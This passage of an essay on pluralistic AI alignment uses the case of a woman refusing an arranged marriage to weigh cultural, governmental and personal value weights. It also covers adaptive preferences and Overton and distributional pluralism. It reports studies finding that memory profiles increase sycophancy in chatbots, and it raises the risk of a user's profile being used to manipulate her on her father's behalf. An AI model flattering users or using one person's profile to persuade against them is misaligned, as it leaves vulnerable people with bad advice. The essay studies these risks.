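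Even this tolerant position counts against "meet him again" when a foreign company runs the assistant, because the company would be helping the community enforce its norm. The case is less clear if the community has built its own assistant. Okin's main objection is that a family can stop a daughter from ever reaching a court. An assistant on her phone can help her before the wedding, without any official entering the home.

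This help may benefit other women too. In the 2001 talk, Okin borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that how easily people can leave a relationship affects how much say they have in it. Okin applies it to divorce, but it also fits engagements. If daughters can refuse, parents have a reason to consult them earlier, including the daughters who end up accepting.

### When people learn to want less

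Using the woman's own weights avoids these problems, but relying on stated preferences raises another. Suppose she had put obedience first and asked how to learn to like the man. She might be expressing a firm conviction, or she might have stopped wanting what she believed she could not have.

Philosophers call the second possibility an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains the philosopher Jon Elster's version, which uses the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he comes to think they are sour and no longer wants them. The change isn't deliberate, and Elster's account doesn't depend on whether the grapes would have been good for him. The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with wellbeing, and observed that deprived people may limit their desires to what seems possible.

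In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can distort people's choices and even their wishes, so she refuses to base political principles on preferences alone. If the woman's priorities were formed this way, an assistant that follows them will repeat the restrictions that produced them.

An assistant that corrects her priorities would be no better placed, since its developer would be deciding what she really wants. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory*, describes a long-standing complaint that Western feminists see other women only as victims or "dupes of patriarchy". In an earlier book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader argued that people with adaptive preferences do not necessarily lack autonomy. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagreed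 and thought Khader too reluctant to criticise other cultures.

The formula allows a middle course, because the assistant can add answers to the list without changing the weights. Adaptation affects what a person thinks is possible, so the assistant could mention options she may not have considered, such as asking for a year's delay or finishing her studies first. These might score poorly under her weights, so the assistant would have to show them alongside the highest-scoring answer. If she still wanted to accept the man, it would help her do that.

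### Governments as authors of the weights

A community can rarely set weights by itself, and a government may offer to set them for it. Okin's account of the women's convention gives a reason to be cautious about such offers. India, Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Israel expressed reservations to the convention, particularly about equal rights in marriage and divorce. Most countries with reservations gave cultural or religious reasons. Okin reports that no country made such reservations to the 1965 convention on racial discrimination.

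India's Supreme Court once ordered a successful lawyer to support the 73-year-old woman he had divorced after 40 years of marriage. Many Muslims objected that a mostly Hindu state was interpreting their law. In 1986, the government accepted the minority's claim to govern itself and passed a law that, in Okin's account, overturned the judgment and left divorced Muslim women without continuing support. In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev summarises the feminist complaint that group rights often turn out to be rights for a group's leaders. A ministry choosing an assistant's weights would probably consult the same leaders. A government hostile to a minority could also choose weights that discourage that minority's customs.

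The policy Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 is vulnerable to this problem because it puts national restrictions above the user's settings. If the state banned advice that went against parents' wishes, the woman's weights would have no effect. But an elected government has a better claim than a foreign company to decide some things, such as the legal age of marriage. One possible division would let governments propose and publish defaults, but not change a user's weights or the fixed limits.

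Local weights may also entrench the priorities they are supposed to reflect. Suppose that, without advice, 60 of every 100 women in the country would accept their family's choice, and the assistant encourages everyone to accept because most people do. If it persuades a tenth of the other 40, the next survey will show that 64 accept. If this happens five times, the figure reaches 76, and the survey appears to confirm that the weights were right.

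A worldwide setting that favoured refusal would have the opposite effect. If it persuaded a tenth of the women who would otherwise accept, the figure would fall from 60 to 35 in five rounds. The rate of a tenth is invented, but under either setting the assistant would change the opinion it is supposed to serve. The safest course is to help each woman with the decision she has made, or help her think it through if she hasn't made one.

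### Personal weights and flattery

Personal weights keep strangers from deciding what counts, but they create a risk of excessive agreement or flattery by the model, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the woman plans to announce her refusal at a family dinner, although she has no savings and nowhere else to stay. An assistant that knows she values independence might praise her courage when it should ask where she will sleep.

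Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American college students, who made an average of 90 requests each. They asked five models for personal advice with and without context from these conversations, and used another model to check whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person seeking it. Adding a short memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

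Later work also suggests that stored profiles in particular increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier conversations themselves. The step that extracts memories from a conversation added substantially to the sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) switched memory off in five models and found much less sycophancy, though about 30% of answers still failed the test. That figure may be too high, because the grading model could see the stored memories even when the tested model could not.

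A set of value weights is also a short profile, so it might have a similar effect, although none of these studies tested one. The results for GPT 5.1 show that the effect isn't inevitable, and *Recalling Too Well* reports two remedies that reduced sycophancy without worsening results on other tests. A developer could also limit what the weights affect. The weights could influence which plan the assistant recommends, but its assessment of the plan's dangers should be the same for every user. The assistant would then warn the woman that she could lose her home, whatever she had said about independence.

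### Isolation and manipulation

An assistant that always agrees with the woman could also draw her away from people who might help. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you* with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, another used one that had a summary of their survey answers, and a third used an ordinary chatbot.

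Personalisation had little effect on most measures. Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but no more so when it had information about them. Those with the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose chatbot used their survey answers did not. The survey group was clearly more comfortable asking experts than users of the ordinary chatbot were, while the difference for friends was borderline. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that chatbot use caused the decline. But it gives no reason to think that a value profile based on a questionnaire would isolate people more than an ordinary assistant does.

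The evidence on manipulation is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages tailored to people's personalities or politics were more persuasive than untailored ones. They also cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that tailoring political arguments had only a small effect compared with other changes, such as using a larger model. In Akbulut and colleagues' own study, the rate at which people disclosed personal information grew slightly faster with the chatbot that had memory, but people didn't report being more open with it. A user's profile may therefore grow without the user noticing.

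The danger to this woman could come from her own family. If her father uses the same service and asks how to change her mind, her profile would show which arguments are most likely to work. A fixed limit should prevent the system from using one person's profile to advise another.

Kirk and colleagues warned in 2023 that personalised models could reinforce people's biases, reduce their identities to stereotypes and narrow the information they see. They called for personalisation "within bounds" and developed the argument in a 2024 article. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) draws on that article and adds two risks to society. Skilled users may get most of the benefits, and public debate may suffer if everyone receives answers that suit their existing views. Such bounds would protect the woman from some bad advice, but not from someone who forces her to open the app. For that protection,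 she would need to be able to delete the profile or never create one.

### Answers without weights

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural and personal adjustment as steerable pluralism, so all three sets of weights in the example are versions of one approach. Sorensen and colleagues describe two other approaches.

In Overton pluralism, the assistant presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules.

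Which answers count as reasonable depends on how the developer frames the question. If the question is whether the woman should marry, "obey your parents" is reasonable by this definition, because many people in her country would agree. If the question is how to tell her parents, only ways of telling them count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could avoid false balance by stating how much support each answer has. In this case that could harm her, because hearing that four fifths of the country disagree with her would add to the pressure she is already under.

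This approach works well for the question as she asked it. Under her own weights, telling her parents scores 0.63 and asking the aunt scores 0.59, so she loses little if the assistant explains both and lets her choose. The assistant doesn't need a profile for this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, so the approach doesn't require a very large system. Its main drawback is length, since a frightened person may want one message she can send tonight.

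In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. If four fifths of people in this country would tell the woman to meet the man again, the model would say so about four times in five. Her advice would depend on chance, and she might get a different answer if she asked again. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey, and acknowledge that it repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

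An assistant could also let the user choose from a range of answers. It could describe the two ways of telling her parents in a sentence each, ask which she prefers, and write only that message. Her choice would replace the weights for this one request, and the system wouldn't need to store it.
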